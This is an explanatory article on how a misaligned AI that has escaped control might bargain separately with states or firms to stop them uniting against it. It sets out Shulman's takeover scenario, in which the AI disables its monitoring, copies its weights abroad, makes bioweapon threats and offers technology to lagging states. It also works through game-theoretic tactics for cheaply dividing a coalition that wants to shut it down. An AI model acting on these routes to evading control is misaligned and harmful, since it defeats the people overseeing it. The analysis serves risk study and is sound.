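# Divide-and-rule bargaining by an AI that offers separate deals to individual states or firms

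## What an AI could offer one state or firm, and what it would want in return

Divide and rule is the practice of dealing with opponents one at a time so that they never combine. Rulers have used it for centuries, and some people who study AI risk think a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve, could use it too. They have in mind an AI that has escaped its developers' control but cannot yet defeat humanity in a fight. Its opponents could stop it if they acted together, but it would have things to offer them, so it might propose a separate deal to one state, company or political faction without the others' consent. Parties that would do better by refusing together than by each dealing with the AI alone form a coalition, even if they have never signed a treaty.

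No AI is known to have split states in this way. Analysts rely on theory, historical cases that are similar to varying degrees, and early measurements of how AI systems negotiate.

### What an escaped AI still needs

Divide-and-rule bargaining makes sense only for an AI of intermediate power. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that, in conflict between AIs and people generally, systems much weaker than people pose little threat and vastly stronger ones hardly need a strategy. An AI between these extremes depends on property that people own and guard.

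Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five such dependencies: datacentres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of electricity. He writes that an AI operating worldwide would need all five, but that some of them alone could keep it running in a single region. One willing host might therefore be enough. He also describes a short period after an escape when the system is capable but has no backup sites and still runs on computers that the authorities can find. At that point, it may most need people to leave it alone. The responses he sets out escalate from isolating one system, through cutting networks and denying computing power, to shutting down power stations, which would do terrible harm to the public. A government that merely declines to take part in these responses already gives the AI something of value.

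Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a simple model to estimate how much people could get from an AI in a bargain. An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them at most a share 1 − θ + γ of all resources. Here θ is the AI's productivity without human help, as a fraction of its full productivity, and γ is the damage people could do to it if talks failed, as a fraction of its full output. If θ is 70 per cent and γ is 10 per cent, people could get at most 40 per cent. Mohseni states as an assumption that θ rises and γ shrinks as AI grows more capable. If Mohseni is right, selling robot factories to an AI would weaken the sellers' position, because each sale would raise θ and so lower what the AI will pay for the next factory.

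### Shulman's scenario

In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of AI, how AIs that had turned against people could take over. Much of Shulman's answer concerned bargaining.

In his story, the AIs first hack the servers they run on and disable the software their developers use to monitor and correct them. They could then wait while unsuspecting people build robots and factories that the AIs secretly control. But some might act sooner, because newer AIs could replace them or someone might discover the hack. An AI that acts early has a great deal of intelligence but very little hardware. Large server farms are few and easy to find, and a government could destroy them.

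An AI could also use threats to deter governments from acting against it. Shulman argues that biological weapons need less equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction, and that an AI able to make one could deter governments roughly as a nuclear power does. Patel thought a country should destroy the AI's server farms even if it expected most of its citizens to die in return, since the alternative was to lose all power to the AI. Shulman replied that leaders would be weighing certain death now against an uncertain future in which they might catch up, or the AI might even keep its promises. He added that the AI might be more selective, releasing a slow disease and protecting only those who surrendered, or threatening individual leaders with assassination. He thought the threat of mass death would not be enough for the AI to take over the world, but could prevent many of the countermeasures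 that governments would otherwise take.

The AI would make its offers to countries that are behind in AI. If the United States and its allies were ahead, for example, an escaped AI could copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a place outside their reach and contact the leaders of North Korea, China or Russia. It would ask for infrastructure and labour to build robots and server farms that it would control. In return, it would offer the technology to catch up, including some with benefits the buyer could check at once. It would also warn that if they refused, the leading powers would keep pulling ahead or another government or organisation would take the deal. The AI could offer a lot because it embodies intellectual property that Shulman called "maybe worth as much as the planet".

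In Shulman's scenario, the AI gives its allies a military advantage over the states that stayed out. It analyzes sensor data to find an enemy's hidden submarines and mobile missiles, and it cripples the states outside the alliance with cyberattacks. Soon nobody dares to attack the allies, industry under the AI's control expands on their soil, and the takeover proceeds from there. Shulman had the conquistadors in mind, who overthrew the Aztec empire with armies made up mostly of local allies.

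Patel did not believe that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. He could picture the AI posing as a criminal gang that wanted a server farm because no cloud company would rent it one, but he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse a deal if they knew it was with an AI.

Shulman listed arguments the AI could make to a government. It could say that it never chose the officials whose rules it was supposed to obey, that it had no built-in hostility to humanity, and that it could afterwards treat its helpers better than everyone else while giving up little. It could also say that if this government refused, others might accept. Shulman added that the AI would argue more skilfully than the best human politician and would have stolen secrets about the person it was bargaining with.

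Most of that reply doesn't answer the objection. A government can distrust a clever argument precisely because a machine made it, and a promise of good treatment later is only as reliable as the AI that makes it. The point about other buyers is much harder to dismiss, because it can persuade a leader who is neither foolish nor trusting. Even if he is convinced that the AI is dangerous, a leader who is also convinced that a rival will sign has to compare the AI arming the rival with the AI arming him.

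The scenario relies on two large assumptions, that AIs have already won the contest over computer security and that science has advanced far beyond its present state. Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day, but that figure covers all routes to takeover, including this one.

### The leader's predicament in game theory

In economics, a party's *outside option* is what it gets if it refuses an offer. Someone with a job offer at 40,000 a year has no reason to accept 35,000 elsewhere. An AI that bargains separately with several states complicates this, because each state's outside option depends on what the others do. In an invented example with five states, each gets 100 while none has a deal. A state without a deal gets 80 when four such states are left, 60 when three are left, 30 when two are left, and 10 when it is the only one.

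An *externality* is a gain or loss that an agreement causes to those who are not party to it, as when a landowner sells a field to an airport and the noise keeps the neighbours awake. Among the five states, the first signature causes each of the other four a loss of 20, or 80 in total, and neither the AI nor the state that signed has to compensate them.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose an AI offers two states the same deal. Each gets 100 if both refuse and 60 if both sign. If only one signs, it gets 120 and the other gets 40. Each state gets 20 more by signing whatever the other does, so both sign and get 60 instead of 100.

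If the reward for signing alone is cut from 120 to 90, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each state should now do whatever it expects the other to do. The AI may not need to make a better offer, since a convincing rumour that the other state is about to sign would also get a state to sign.

A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. If a kingdom gives up its border fortress in exchange for peace, for example, the neighbour that now holds the fortress may demand a province next. Goldstein expects rapid jumps in AI capability to cause commitment problems between AIs and people. Whether an AI could still bind itself to a bargain is a large, separate question.

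### Who could sell what

States and firms control different things that the AI lacks. None of the trades below has taken place, and they are inferred from what each party controls.

| Party | What the AI would want from it | What the AI could offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Great power | Restraint: no strike on datacentres, no part in a joint shutdown. Also factories and electricity on a large scale | A military lead over its main rival, or exemption from attack |
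| Lagging state | Land, power stations, labour, and a refuge that other governments cannot easily enter | Technology to catch up with the leaders, and weapons |
| Chip or cloud company | Processors and server time, with few questions about the customer | Better chip designs, more efficient software, money |
| AI developer | Permissions inside its systems, a hand in training the next model, silence towards the authorities | Faster research and an edge over competitors |
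| Faction within a government | Delay, inside information, and perhaps later the state itself | Secrets about its opponents, money, protection |

A great power's restraint is probably the most valuable thing the AI could buy, and the great power gives up nothing at the time of the sale. The lagging state is in a weaker position than Shulman's story suggests, because many countries have land and electricity. Mohseni proves that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its outside option, however badly the AI needs the goods. Suppliers who control the goods jointly can avoid this, so states would benefit from bargaining together even if they had no objection to the AI and only wanted a good price. Real states are not identical, and one with spare power stations and few neighbours could charge more than it could in the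 model.

A company that makes something nobody else can make is in a better position. In an example Mohseni computed, a small group owns the one thing the AI depends on. Even though the AI does not care about the group at all, the group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. The rest of the population loses that protection much earlier.

An AI may not need to offer an AI developer anything in exchange for access. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading companies already delegate a growing share of their research to AI agents, and there is a significant chance that they will eventually hand parts of it to a misaligned agent with permissions like an employee's.

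States in a regional war might be similarly careless. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that such wars make governments more likely to deploy misaligned systems and to give them risky powers, in conditions that make the danger harder to notice. The paper presents this hypothesis as less grounded in evidence than its claims about escalation and terrorism. The hypothesis also concerns systems that governments deploy, which need not have escaped from anyone. Still, Shulman's AI would want to find a government that is losing a war and offer it a deal.

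A faction is the smallest party an AI could bargain with and may accept the least, since it can profit from a deal that harms its own country. It would most want damaging material on its opponents, and an AI might hold plenty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists stealing sensitive information and breaking into critical systems as ways a misaligned AI could gain bargaining leverage.

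### When people make the offers

Much of the recent writing about deals with AIs concerns the opposite situation, in which the AI is weak and the developer makes the offer. An AI that probably could not take over, and that expects a more capable successor to replace it soon, has poor alternatives to a deal. Its developer might therefore buy its cooperation with money, computing time or a promise of later resources. In exchange, the AI would work honestly or hand over evidence of its own misalignment. Some proposals include a foundation that would hold the payment and act for the AI, because the AI cannot own property or sue.

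Transformer's 2026 overview *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a first small trial of the idea. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, and they backed the objection with up to 4,000 dollars for causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a simple promise to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The trial is some evidence that a model responds to offers, but it shows very little about what paying it achieves.

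Transformer also reports reasons for doubt. Developers often deceive models in tests, so a model has good reason to suspect a trick. An agreement with one running copy may not bind the others. A bounty for proof of past scheming could teach an AI to scheme and save the evidence to claim the reward.

In these proposals, people divide the AIs from one another. An early AI that confesses helps its developers against later AIs it might otherwise have sided with. This trade depends on the AI being weak and on people being able to check its work, whereas Shulman's AI is strong enough to choose which states or firms it deals with.

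Formal work on conflict between people and AIs often treats humanity as a single player. Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to two parties, AI and humanity. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models one human authority choosing between trusting an AI and striking first. The resulting game resembles a stag hunt, with a peaceful outcome and a hostile one. Because each model has only one human player, neither can represent a state or firm breaking with the others. Mohseni splits humanity into groups of competing sellers, but his result concerns the price they get, not the order in which an AI might approach them.

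Plans for responding to the emergency have multiplied since 2025. Gruetzemacher lists frameworks from the research institutes RAND and Apollo, among others, on topics such as preparedness and coordination between institutions. His own plan relies on a coordinated international response once an incident spreads beyond a single datacentre, and it explicitly leaves out geopolitics. Yet he writes that removing an AI that has established itself around the world will require either coordination or action inside other countries without their permission. If one government has agreed to shelter the AI in exchange for something, the only remaining option is to act inside that country without its permission.

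## What counts as divide and rule, and what does not

Governments and firms make separate deals all the time. A country signs a trade treaty without asking its allies, or one of several companies in a lawsuit settles while the rest fight on, and often nobody is worse off. A separate deal with an AI is a *divide-and-rule offer* only if it meets three conditions:

1. The members of the coalition would be better off in total if they all refused than if they dealt with the AI separately.
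2. The deal takes effect with fewer than all of them.
3. The deal harms the members it leaves out, and the AI gains from that harm.

A member that accepts a separate deal is a *signatory*, and one that has accepted none is a *free member*.

In the earlier example, each of the five states gets 100 while all are free, and a free state gets 80 once another has signed. If the AI pays one state 110, that state gains 10 and the other four lose 80 between them, so the total falls from 500 to 430. If the AI expects to fight the free states later, it gains from their loss, and the offer meets all three conditions. If the AI instead paid all five states 110 and kept its word, they would have 550 in total, and the AI would simply have bought what it wanted on terms that left every state better off.

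The definition includes the AI's gain so as to exclude deals that harm others only as a side effect. An AI that buys a great deal of copper from one country raises the price of copper for everyone, but it would have paid that country just as much if prices elsewhere had stayed the same. In a divide-and-rule deal, the AI would offer less, or nothing, if the deal left the other members as strong as before. Outsiders can rarely know what an AI would have paid in other circumstances, so they will often have to judge by who is harmed.

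### Divide and rule in two games

People use the phrase "divide and conquer" for many unrelated things. The blog post *Divide and conquer!* lists examples from a few weeks of news, including car makers dividing and conquering their dealerships and interior designers doing the same with small rooms, and raises the question of whether the phrase means anything. The post introduces *Divide and Conquer*, a paper by the law and economics scholars Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), which treats the maxim as a loose label for several related ideas and sorts the mechanisms by the game the victims are playing.

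Posner, Spier and Vermeule use two games to analyse divide and rule. In the stag hunt, players may fail to cooperate because they want to be safe. In a prisoner's dilemma that the same players repeat with no fixed end, they are tempted to stop cooperating for a quick gain. In the 2009 working-paper version, Posner, Spier and Vermeule add a third party who does not play but would lose if the players cooperated. This third party can sabotage the players' communications, pay bribes or impose penalties.

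Suppose two states can each search for an AI's hidden server farms. The search succeeds if both take part, but a state that searches alone fails and provokes the AI. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists state A's first.

| Stag hunt | B searches | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A searches | 100, 100 | 20, 60 |
| A stays out | 60, 20 | 60, 60 |

Staying out is like hunting hare, which carries no risk, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out in *The Stag Hunt*. Staying out is worth 60, while searching is worth 100 if the other state searches too and 20 if it doesn't, so a state should search if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If the AI corrupts the messages between the two capitals until each government puts that likelihood at 40 per cent, both stay out and the AI has paid them nothing.

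A bribe of 20 for staying out raises the confidence each state needs to 75 per cent. A penalty of 20 for searching has the same effect but costs less, because if both states stay out, the AI pays 40 in bribes but has no penalty to carry out. The AI can also ensure that both stay out by paying only one of them. If it pays A 50 to stay out, A gets 110 for staying out and at most 100 for searching. B would then have to search alone, so it also stays out and gets 60, with no bribe.

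Now suppose the two states have agreed not to sell electricity to the AI, and each can secretly break the ban. The payoffs are for one year.

| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the ban | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| A sells | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

If there were only one year, both states would sell. The ban can still survive because there may be a next year. Suppose each state keeps the ban until it finds that the other has sold, and then sells every year from then on. Suppose also that each year there is a 70 per cent chance of another. If both keep the ban, each can expect about 167 in total. If one sells, it gets 80 this year and can expect another 70 afterwards, for a total of 150, so each state does better by keeping the ban.

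A single bribe of 20 would break the ban. The state that takes it and sells expects a total of 170, 3 more than it would get by keeping the ban, while its neighbour's expected total falls from 167 to 80. A penalty of 6 a year on every state that keeps the ban would also break it. Forged evidence of secret sales would too, because each state decides whether to keep the ban based on what it believes the other did last year. The AI might need neither money nor forgery if it could persuade the states that their arrangement will soon end, since selling becomes the better choice once the chance of another year falls below 60 per cent.

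Bribery is the only one of these tactics that is plainly an offer. Corrupting messages and forging evidence are divide and rule in a wider sense, but they give a member nothing to accept or refuse. Threats are harder to classify. An AI that threatens everyone and then promises to spare whoever stays out, as in Shulman's story of the slow disease, is offering protection from a danger it created, which a state can accept.

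Posner and colleagues also discuss when divide and conquer makes society better off. Antitrust law is one of their applications, and most people are glad when a price-fixing cartel falls apart. Calling an offer divide and rule means that the members would do better united, which may be good or bad for everyone else, so the term doesn't imply that the offer is wrong.

### Concessions and pressure

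The two games treat a bribe and a penalty of equal size as almost equivalent, but scholars of international relations doubt that they are. They call a state's attempt to split a hostile alliance, or to keep one from forming, a *wedge strategy*. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, the political scientist Timothy Crawford (2011) argues that the wedge strategies likely to have large effects rely on "selective accommodation", in which a state offers concessions and other inducements to some opponents and withholds them from others.

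Defenders use selective accommodation to neutralise a lesser enemy that might join the main one. Expansionists use it to stop others from uniting against them, by getting each possible opponent to leave the fighting to someone else, join the stronger side or hide. An escaped AI that wants to grow resembles the expansionist and would benefit from any of those three responses.

Pressure tends to work less well than concessions because a state under threat has a new reason to want allies. It may also conclude that a power willing to threaten it once will do so again. A concession instead gives the state something to lose by staying in the alliance. The payoff tables above leave out both reactions to threats, because a penalty in those tables changes what a state gets but not what it thinks of whoever imposed it.

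Concessions do not always succeed either. At a 2022 panel summarised in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022), Crawford set out what a divider should consider before trying. It has to decide which opponent is its main adversary and which state it wants to move. It should judge that state's worth by how much harder the adversary would be to influence if the two moved closer together. It also needs what he calls reward power, the ability to outbid the adversary on what the target cares about most, without anyone else's help and within a reasonable time. Crawford advises modest goals, because persuading a target to be neutral may take much smaller concessions than persuading it to change sides. The divider's own allies may also object.

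By these standards, an escaped AI would have some advantages. If it had the technology that Shulman imagines, it could offer a state that is behind more of what that state most wants than almost anyone else could. It might need only neutrality from a great power, and it would have no allies to object unless it had already acquired some. Its weakness is that much of what it could promise would arrive only after the target had given up something valuable, whereas a state can hand over money or territory within months.

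Crawford also drew attention to alliances that decide by unanimity. Any NATO member can veto an alliance decision, so an opponent can gain a great deal by winning over even one very weak ally. If a coalition against an AI required every member's consent before a joint shutdown, the AI could likewise block the shutdown by winning over one member.

Evidence from recent cases mostly suggests that concessions help to divide alliances. In *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg (2022) studied six recent attempts by China or Russia to weaken American alliances, and three older cases. They found two clear successes: Russia divided Turkey from NATO by selling Turkey arms, and in the 1970s the United States pressed and then rewarded Egypt until it left the Soviet camp. In the four cases where the divider offered no reward, it failed, and in three of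 those it drove the target closer to its ally. For example, after years of Chinese coercion and subversion, Australia entered a new security partnership with Britain and the United States.

Nine cases is a small sample, and the study is not an independent test of Crawford's theory because he advised on it and reviewed a draft. The comparison is also uneven, because China and Russia often turned to pressure after rewards had failed, so pressure was tried on some of the most stubborn targets. A divider that offers nothing may also have nothing the target wants, in which case its failure is little evidence about threats as such. Wallsh and colleagues themselves emphasize reward power, which is consistent with that interpretation.

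Yasuhiro Izumikawa, in *To Coerce or Reward?* (2013), replied to Crawford that many historical cases do not fit his argument. Dividers usually prefer rewards, Izumikawa argues, but they turn to coercion when the target's close alignment with the main enemy poses a grave threat and the divider has too little reward power to break it. He draws his cases from American policy towards the alliance between China and the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. Andrew Taffer, who co-wrote the study of nine cases, said on the 2022 panel that the United States eventually split that alliance by applying pressure first and making concessions later. Izumikawa's theory does more to explain why a divider would coerce than to show that coercion works, but the order of events Taffer describes suggests that pressure can make a later deal easier to reach.

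Yin (2022) similarly concludes in *Accommodation or Coercion*, a dissertation on China's choices, that a great power with strong leverage over its target relies mainly on concessions, supplemented by pressure. When its leverage is weak and the target cooperates closely with the adversary on security, the great power relies mainly on pressure and uses concessions as the supplement. Shulman's AI behaves in much the same way, offering technology to countries that are behind and trying to frighten off those that already lead.

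Most of this research concerns alliances with treaties and clear members. In *Designing Wedge Strategies*, Yin and Papa (2025) examine how the United States chose its wedge strategies in the Indo-Pacific and after Russia invaded Ukraine. They argue that scholars need to rethink which factors make these strategies work as the United States faces groupings like BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. A coalition against an AI might look more like BRICS than NATO. Its members could include bitter rivals with no treaty between them, and some might not know they belonged to it until the AI approached one of them.

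### Four similar practices

Some rulers benefit from quarrels they did nothing to start. The Roman historian Tacitus prayed that the tribes beyond the frontier would go on hating one another, which required no effort or deal from Rome. An AI could likewise exploit an existing split by hiding its servers in a disputed border region where neither army would let the other's inspectors in. If the AI then arms one of the two sides, it has made a separate deal, and the harm to count is whatever the arms add to the damage the quarrel was already doing. The line between exploiting a split and creating one is hard to draw in practice, and historians still argue over whether the British created the divisions they used to rule India or found them there.

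Someone may negotiate with several parties one at a time simply because separate talks are easier to schedule and let each party discuss what matters to it. The order of the talks can also serve an innocent purpose. Münster and Reisinger (2026), in *Bargaining Power and the Optimal Sequence of Negotiations*, model one party that negotiates with two others in turn, when each agreement affects the party outside it. They find that the total gain is highest if the talks begin with the stronger of the two, whether the agreements help or harm outsiders. A negotiator who insists that each party keep its terms secret from the others deserves more suspicion, because someone who only wants convenience should not mind if the parties see each other's terms. Firms also have ordinary reasons for secrecy, however.

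Bribing a leader to act against his own country differs from divide and rule because the loser is the country he is supposed to represent. A state that accepts a divide-and-rule offer can be acting faithfully for its own citizens, who may be better off than if it had refused. The remedies also differ, since auditors and prosecutors can act against a minister with a secret account but have no grounds to act against a government that openly signs the best deal available to it. An AI could combine the two by paying a president to sign a deal that harms his country and harms its allies even more. If the factions within a state are treated as a coalition, buying off one of them is divide and rule on a smaller scale.

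Conquering opponents one at a time is the practice most easily mistaken for divide-and-rule bargaining. Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's communists after the Second World War, called it "salami tactics", because he removed his rivals slice by slice. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, explain it with a model of one attacker and two possible victims. Each victim would rather fight alongside the other than surrender, and would rather surrender than fight alone. Only the attacker knows how much each conquest is worth to it, so when it attacks the first victim, the second has to guess whether the attacker will come for it next. If the danger looks small enough, the second stays out, the first surrenders, and the attacker is free to attack the second.

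Suppose that a victim loses 100 if it is conquered and 50 on average if it joins a joint fight. The bystander should then join if it thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to be next. That likelihood depends on *c*, the cost of an attack as a fraction of the most that a victim could be worth. In the simplest version of the model, the attacker values the first victim at least as highly as the second, and every such pair of values is equally likely. If the attacker expects the first victim to surrender, the chance that it will also want the second is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 0.2, the chance is 67 per cent and the bystander joins the fight. If *c* is 0.5, the chance is 33 per cent and the bystander can reasonably stay out. A higher cost discourages attacks, but it also makes division easier once an attack has happened, because bystanders assume that the attacker must have had a special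 reason to attack that victim.

Nobody in this model pays the bystander, and any mistake it makes is about the attacker's aims. If both victims knew that both were targets, they would fight together. By contrast, a state can sign a divide-and-rule offer knowing exactly what the AI intends, because it expects others to sign. Che and colleagues themselves distinguish their mechanism from earlier economic work on *discriminatory offers*, which give different members different terms. They also rule out coordination failures by letting the bystander see whether the first victim resists before it makes its own decision.

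The same aggressor could use both methods. Che and colleagues show that a neutrality or non-aggression pact, which is a separate deal, can reassure the bystander and leave the first victim exposed. An AI might disable one country's power grid, tell the neighbouring countries that it was responding to a raid on its servers, and offer each of them a non-aggression pact.

### Hard cases

Suppose an AI has been attacking several cities, and one government gets it to spare a single city in return for leaving one of the AI's datacentres alone. If nobody else is worse off, this is not a divide-and-rule offer, however much the other governments resent it. But local ceasefires that harm nobody are probably rare, because a ceasefire in one place often frees forces for use in another. If the AI had been using a tenth of its computing power against the spared city and now turns that tenth on the next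 one, the deal has harmed someone. The deal also does harm if the coalition needed to shut down the datacentre.

A deal could be a divide-and-rule offer even if part of it helps everyone. Suppose a state trades electricity to the AI for details of a flaw in hospital software and publishes them at once. The warning benefits each of the other four states by 5. If the electricity strengthens the AI enough to harm each of them by 8, they are worse off by 3, and the deal could still be divide and rule. If the harm were only 2, it would not count. The buyer's good intentions do not affect the result, and an AI that understood this could attach a useful public warning to almost any bargain to make it look harmless.

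An offer open to everyone on equal terms can still be divide and rule. Suppose the AI announces that it will pay 85 to any of the five states that signs. While all are free, each gets 100, so no state wants to sign first. But once a state expects at least one other to sign, refusing is worth at most 80, so it should sign too. All five could end up with 85 each, or 425 in total, instead of the 500 they would have kept by refusing. The offer counts as divide and rule because each signature takes effect on its own and harms the states that have not yet signed. It would not count if the AI made the deal void unless all five signed, because each state would then be choosing between 85 and 100, and any one of them could keep all five free by refusing.

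The most uncomfortable case is a member that the coalition itself treats badly. Suppose the five states still produce 500 together, but four of them take 115 each and leave the fifth with 40, perhaps because its power stations are the ones that have to close. The AI offers the fifth state 60, and if it signs, the other four lose 20 each, or 80 in all. This is still a divide-and-rule offer, even though the fifth state would do better with the AI than it did in the coalition, because the definition is based on the members' total and not on each member's present share. The other four could have kept the fifth state by giving up a little over 20 between them, which would have saved them almost 60. If anyone calls the fifth state a traitor, it can fairly reply that its partners could have matched the AI's offer and chose not to.

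## What it costs to buy a coalition member by member

The coalition in the last example lost its fifth state because the other four had treated that state badly. An AI can also buy a coalition cheaply when its members treat one another fairly. In the original example, five free states get 100 each, or 500 in total, yet an AI could sign all five for about 280 without deceiving any of them.

### Five offers that win five states

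As before, the payoff to a state that hasn't signed falls from 100 to 80, 60, 30 and 10 as the others sign. A state that signs gets only what the AI pays it. Suppose the AI announces five binding, public offers at once, and each state then decides alone.

| State | Offer | Most it can get by refusing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 100 | The other four might all refuse too |
| B | 81 | 80 | A will sign |
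| C | 61 | 60 | A and B will sign |
| D | 31 | 30 | A, B and C will sign |
| E | 11 | 10 | All the others will sign |

A does better by signing, whatever the others do, because no free state ever gets more than 100. B can read A's offer and work out that A will sign. That leaves at most four free states, so B can get no more than 80 by refusing. C reasons the same way about A and B, and D about A, B and C. E can see that it will be the last free state if it refuses. The offers add up to 285, and the AI could get closer to 280 if each offer exceeded the state's best payoff from refusing by less than 1.

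E gets 11, the least of the five, for giving up the same thing A sold for 101. This is because the AI put E at the bottom of the list, not because E is weaker or more foolish than A, and the AI could have put any of the others there. Even A ends up only 1 better off than when all five were free.

The AI saves 220 because it does not pay for the harm that each signature does to the members who have not yet signed. When A signs, the other four lose 80 in total. When B signs, the remaining three lose 20 each, or 60 in total. When C signs, D and E lose 30 each, or 60 in total, and when D signs, E loses 20.

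Real states differ in size, so the order in which the AI signs them affects the price. Suppose one state always gets half as much as the others would, from 50 when all are free down to 5 when it is the last, but its signing harms the others just as much. Buying all five states costs about 275 if the AI puts this state last and about 230 if it puts this state first, because the first state needs the most generous terms and this one has the least to lose. Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* proves a general result of this kind. For a large class of games, a buyer who fears that the members will coordinate against it does best to rank them by a weight (here, the state's size), start with the lowest, and make each willing to sign given that those before it will.

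### Customers who sign away a competitor

Economists developed much of this theory in debates about monopolies. A monopolist may ask its customers to sign exclusive contracts promising not to buy from a rival. Chicago School antitrust scholars thought these contracts could not profitably keep a rival out. They reasoned that customers would want compensation for the lower prices they were giving up, and that a monopoly costs its customers more than it earns the monopolist.

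Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, replied with an example of 100 customers and a rival that needs at least 15 of them to produce at low cost. Once 86 have signed, the rival stays away. A customer who expects the others to sign expects to pay the monopoly price anyway, and so loses nothing by signing. If customers expect one another to refuse, they all refuse. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning nobody would gain by changing only their own decision.

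In another of their examples, the monopolist earns 10 from each of 100 customers, and each customer loses 14 if the rival stays out. If the monopolist must sign 90 customers and pay each one's full loss, it spends 1,260 to earn 1,000. If 71 signatures are enough, it spends 994 and keeps 6. The other 29 customers get nothing, though all 100 pay the monopoly price. Together, the customers lose 1,400 and get 994 back.

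Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of this analysis in 2000. They showed that a seller free to make discriminatory offers does not have to rely on its customers failing to coordinate, because it can divide them by paying some well and others badly. In a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked them for the improvement but still maintained that exclusion is normally too expensive to be worth buying and works only under limited conditions.

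The five states are vulnerable to both methods. If each expected the other four to sign, the AI could offer each state 11, or 55 in total, but none would accept 11 if they expected the others to refuse. Paying 280 in total gets all five to sign whatever they expect the others to do.

An AI that wanted the lower price would try to influence those expectations. Rasmusen and colleagues suggest that a seller can make sudden offers that soon expire, which leaves customers no time to talk. The offer itself may also discourage them, because each customer knows that the seller gains nothing unless enough others sign, and may conclude that the seller has good reason to expect success. But Rasmusen and colleagues consider exclusion unlikely when customers can communicate easily, because all of them prefer that everyone refuse.

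Discussion helps less against the list of unequal offers, because A would still take 101 unless the others paid it to refuse. They could afford to, since A's signature alone costs them 80. If the five signatures are worth less than 500 to the AI, the states could outbid it, provided they can pool their money and enforce their own agreement.

### What the buyer leaves out of its sums

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, gives the general theory. One buyer makes binding public offers to any number of members, and the members settle on the equilibrium that the buyer likes best. The buyer then pays each signatory exactly what it would get by refusing while the others sign. Its profit is

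*f*(*x*) + Σ *u*ᵢ(*x*) − Σ *u*ᵢ(0, *x*₋ᵢ)

where *x* lists the trades, *f* is the buyer's benefit from them before payments, *u*ᵢ is member *i*'s benefit, and *u*ᵢ(0, *x*₋ᵢ) is what member *i* gets if it alone does not trade. The first two terms are the total gain of everyone involved, including the buyer. The last is the sum of the members' outside options.

If a member's outside option did not depend on the others' trades, the buyer would choose whatever was best for the whole group. When each trade lowers the other members' outside options, the buyer has a reason to sign too many members, because each signature lets it pay the others less. Segal proves this for cases where the total gain depends only on the members' total trade and all members trade in units of the same size. The five-state example meets both conditions.

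The prices below leave out the small extra amount that makes a state prefer to sign.

| States signed | Price if signatories expect each other to sign | Price that works whatever they expect | Price if the AI paid for all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 160 | 180 | 320 |
| 3 | 180 | 240 | 440 |
| 4 | 120 | 270 | 490 |
| 5 | 50 | 280 | 500 |

With favourable expectations, the price rises from 100 for one state to 180 for three, then falls to 50 for all five. An AI that wanted only one country's power stations would therefore pay half as much if it bought all five states. Even at the higher prices in the next column, the fifth state adds only 10 to the total.

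Suppose five signatures are worth 300 to the AI. It would pay 280 for them and keep 20, even though the deal replaces something worth 500 with something worth 300. Segal's total includes the buyer's gain as well as the members' losses, so a deal worth 600 to the AI would pass his efficiency test. He notes that the test has no moral force when the contracts also affect outsiders, and an AI's deals with governments would affect billions of them.

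All of this depends on each deal hurting the states that have not signed. Suppose instead that each deal made the AI less hostile to everyone, so that a free state gained 10 whenever another state signed. A state that refused while the other four signed would get 140, so the AI would have to pay 140 to each of the five, or 700 in all. Company takeovers can have this problem, because when a bidder would improve a company, each shareholder would rather keep their shares and let the others sell.

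A buyer can do better still by making each member's outcome depend on every member's answer. In the five-state example, the AI could ask each state to pay 89 and promise to leave all five free. The same agreement would say that if any state refuses, the other four become signatories, which leaves the refuser with 10. A state that expects the others to agree prefers to pay 89 and keep 11. The AI collects 445, and the coalition formally survives but has lost nearly all its value to the AI. Segal's result implies that the AI should prefer these payments to the signatures as long as five signatures are worth less than 500 to it.

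Such threats are hard to use on large groups. Segal supposes that each member has a small chance of failing to answer an offer, perhaps because a message is lost. If that chance is 1 per cent, five states will all answer 95 per cent of the time, but a thousand firms will all answer only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the buyer could hardly let a single missing reply change its whole plan. Segal finds that, under fairly general conditions, members of very large groups come to treat their own decisions as having no effect on the total.

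### Why the AI would want its best offer known

The list of five offers works because B can see A's offer. Suppose instead that the AI makes its offers secretly, and that a state that receives a surprising offer still assumes the others got the offers it expected. Economists call this *passive beliefs*.

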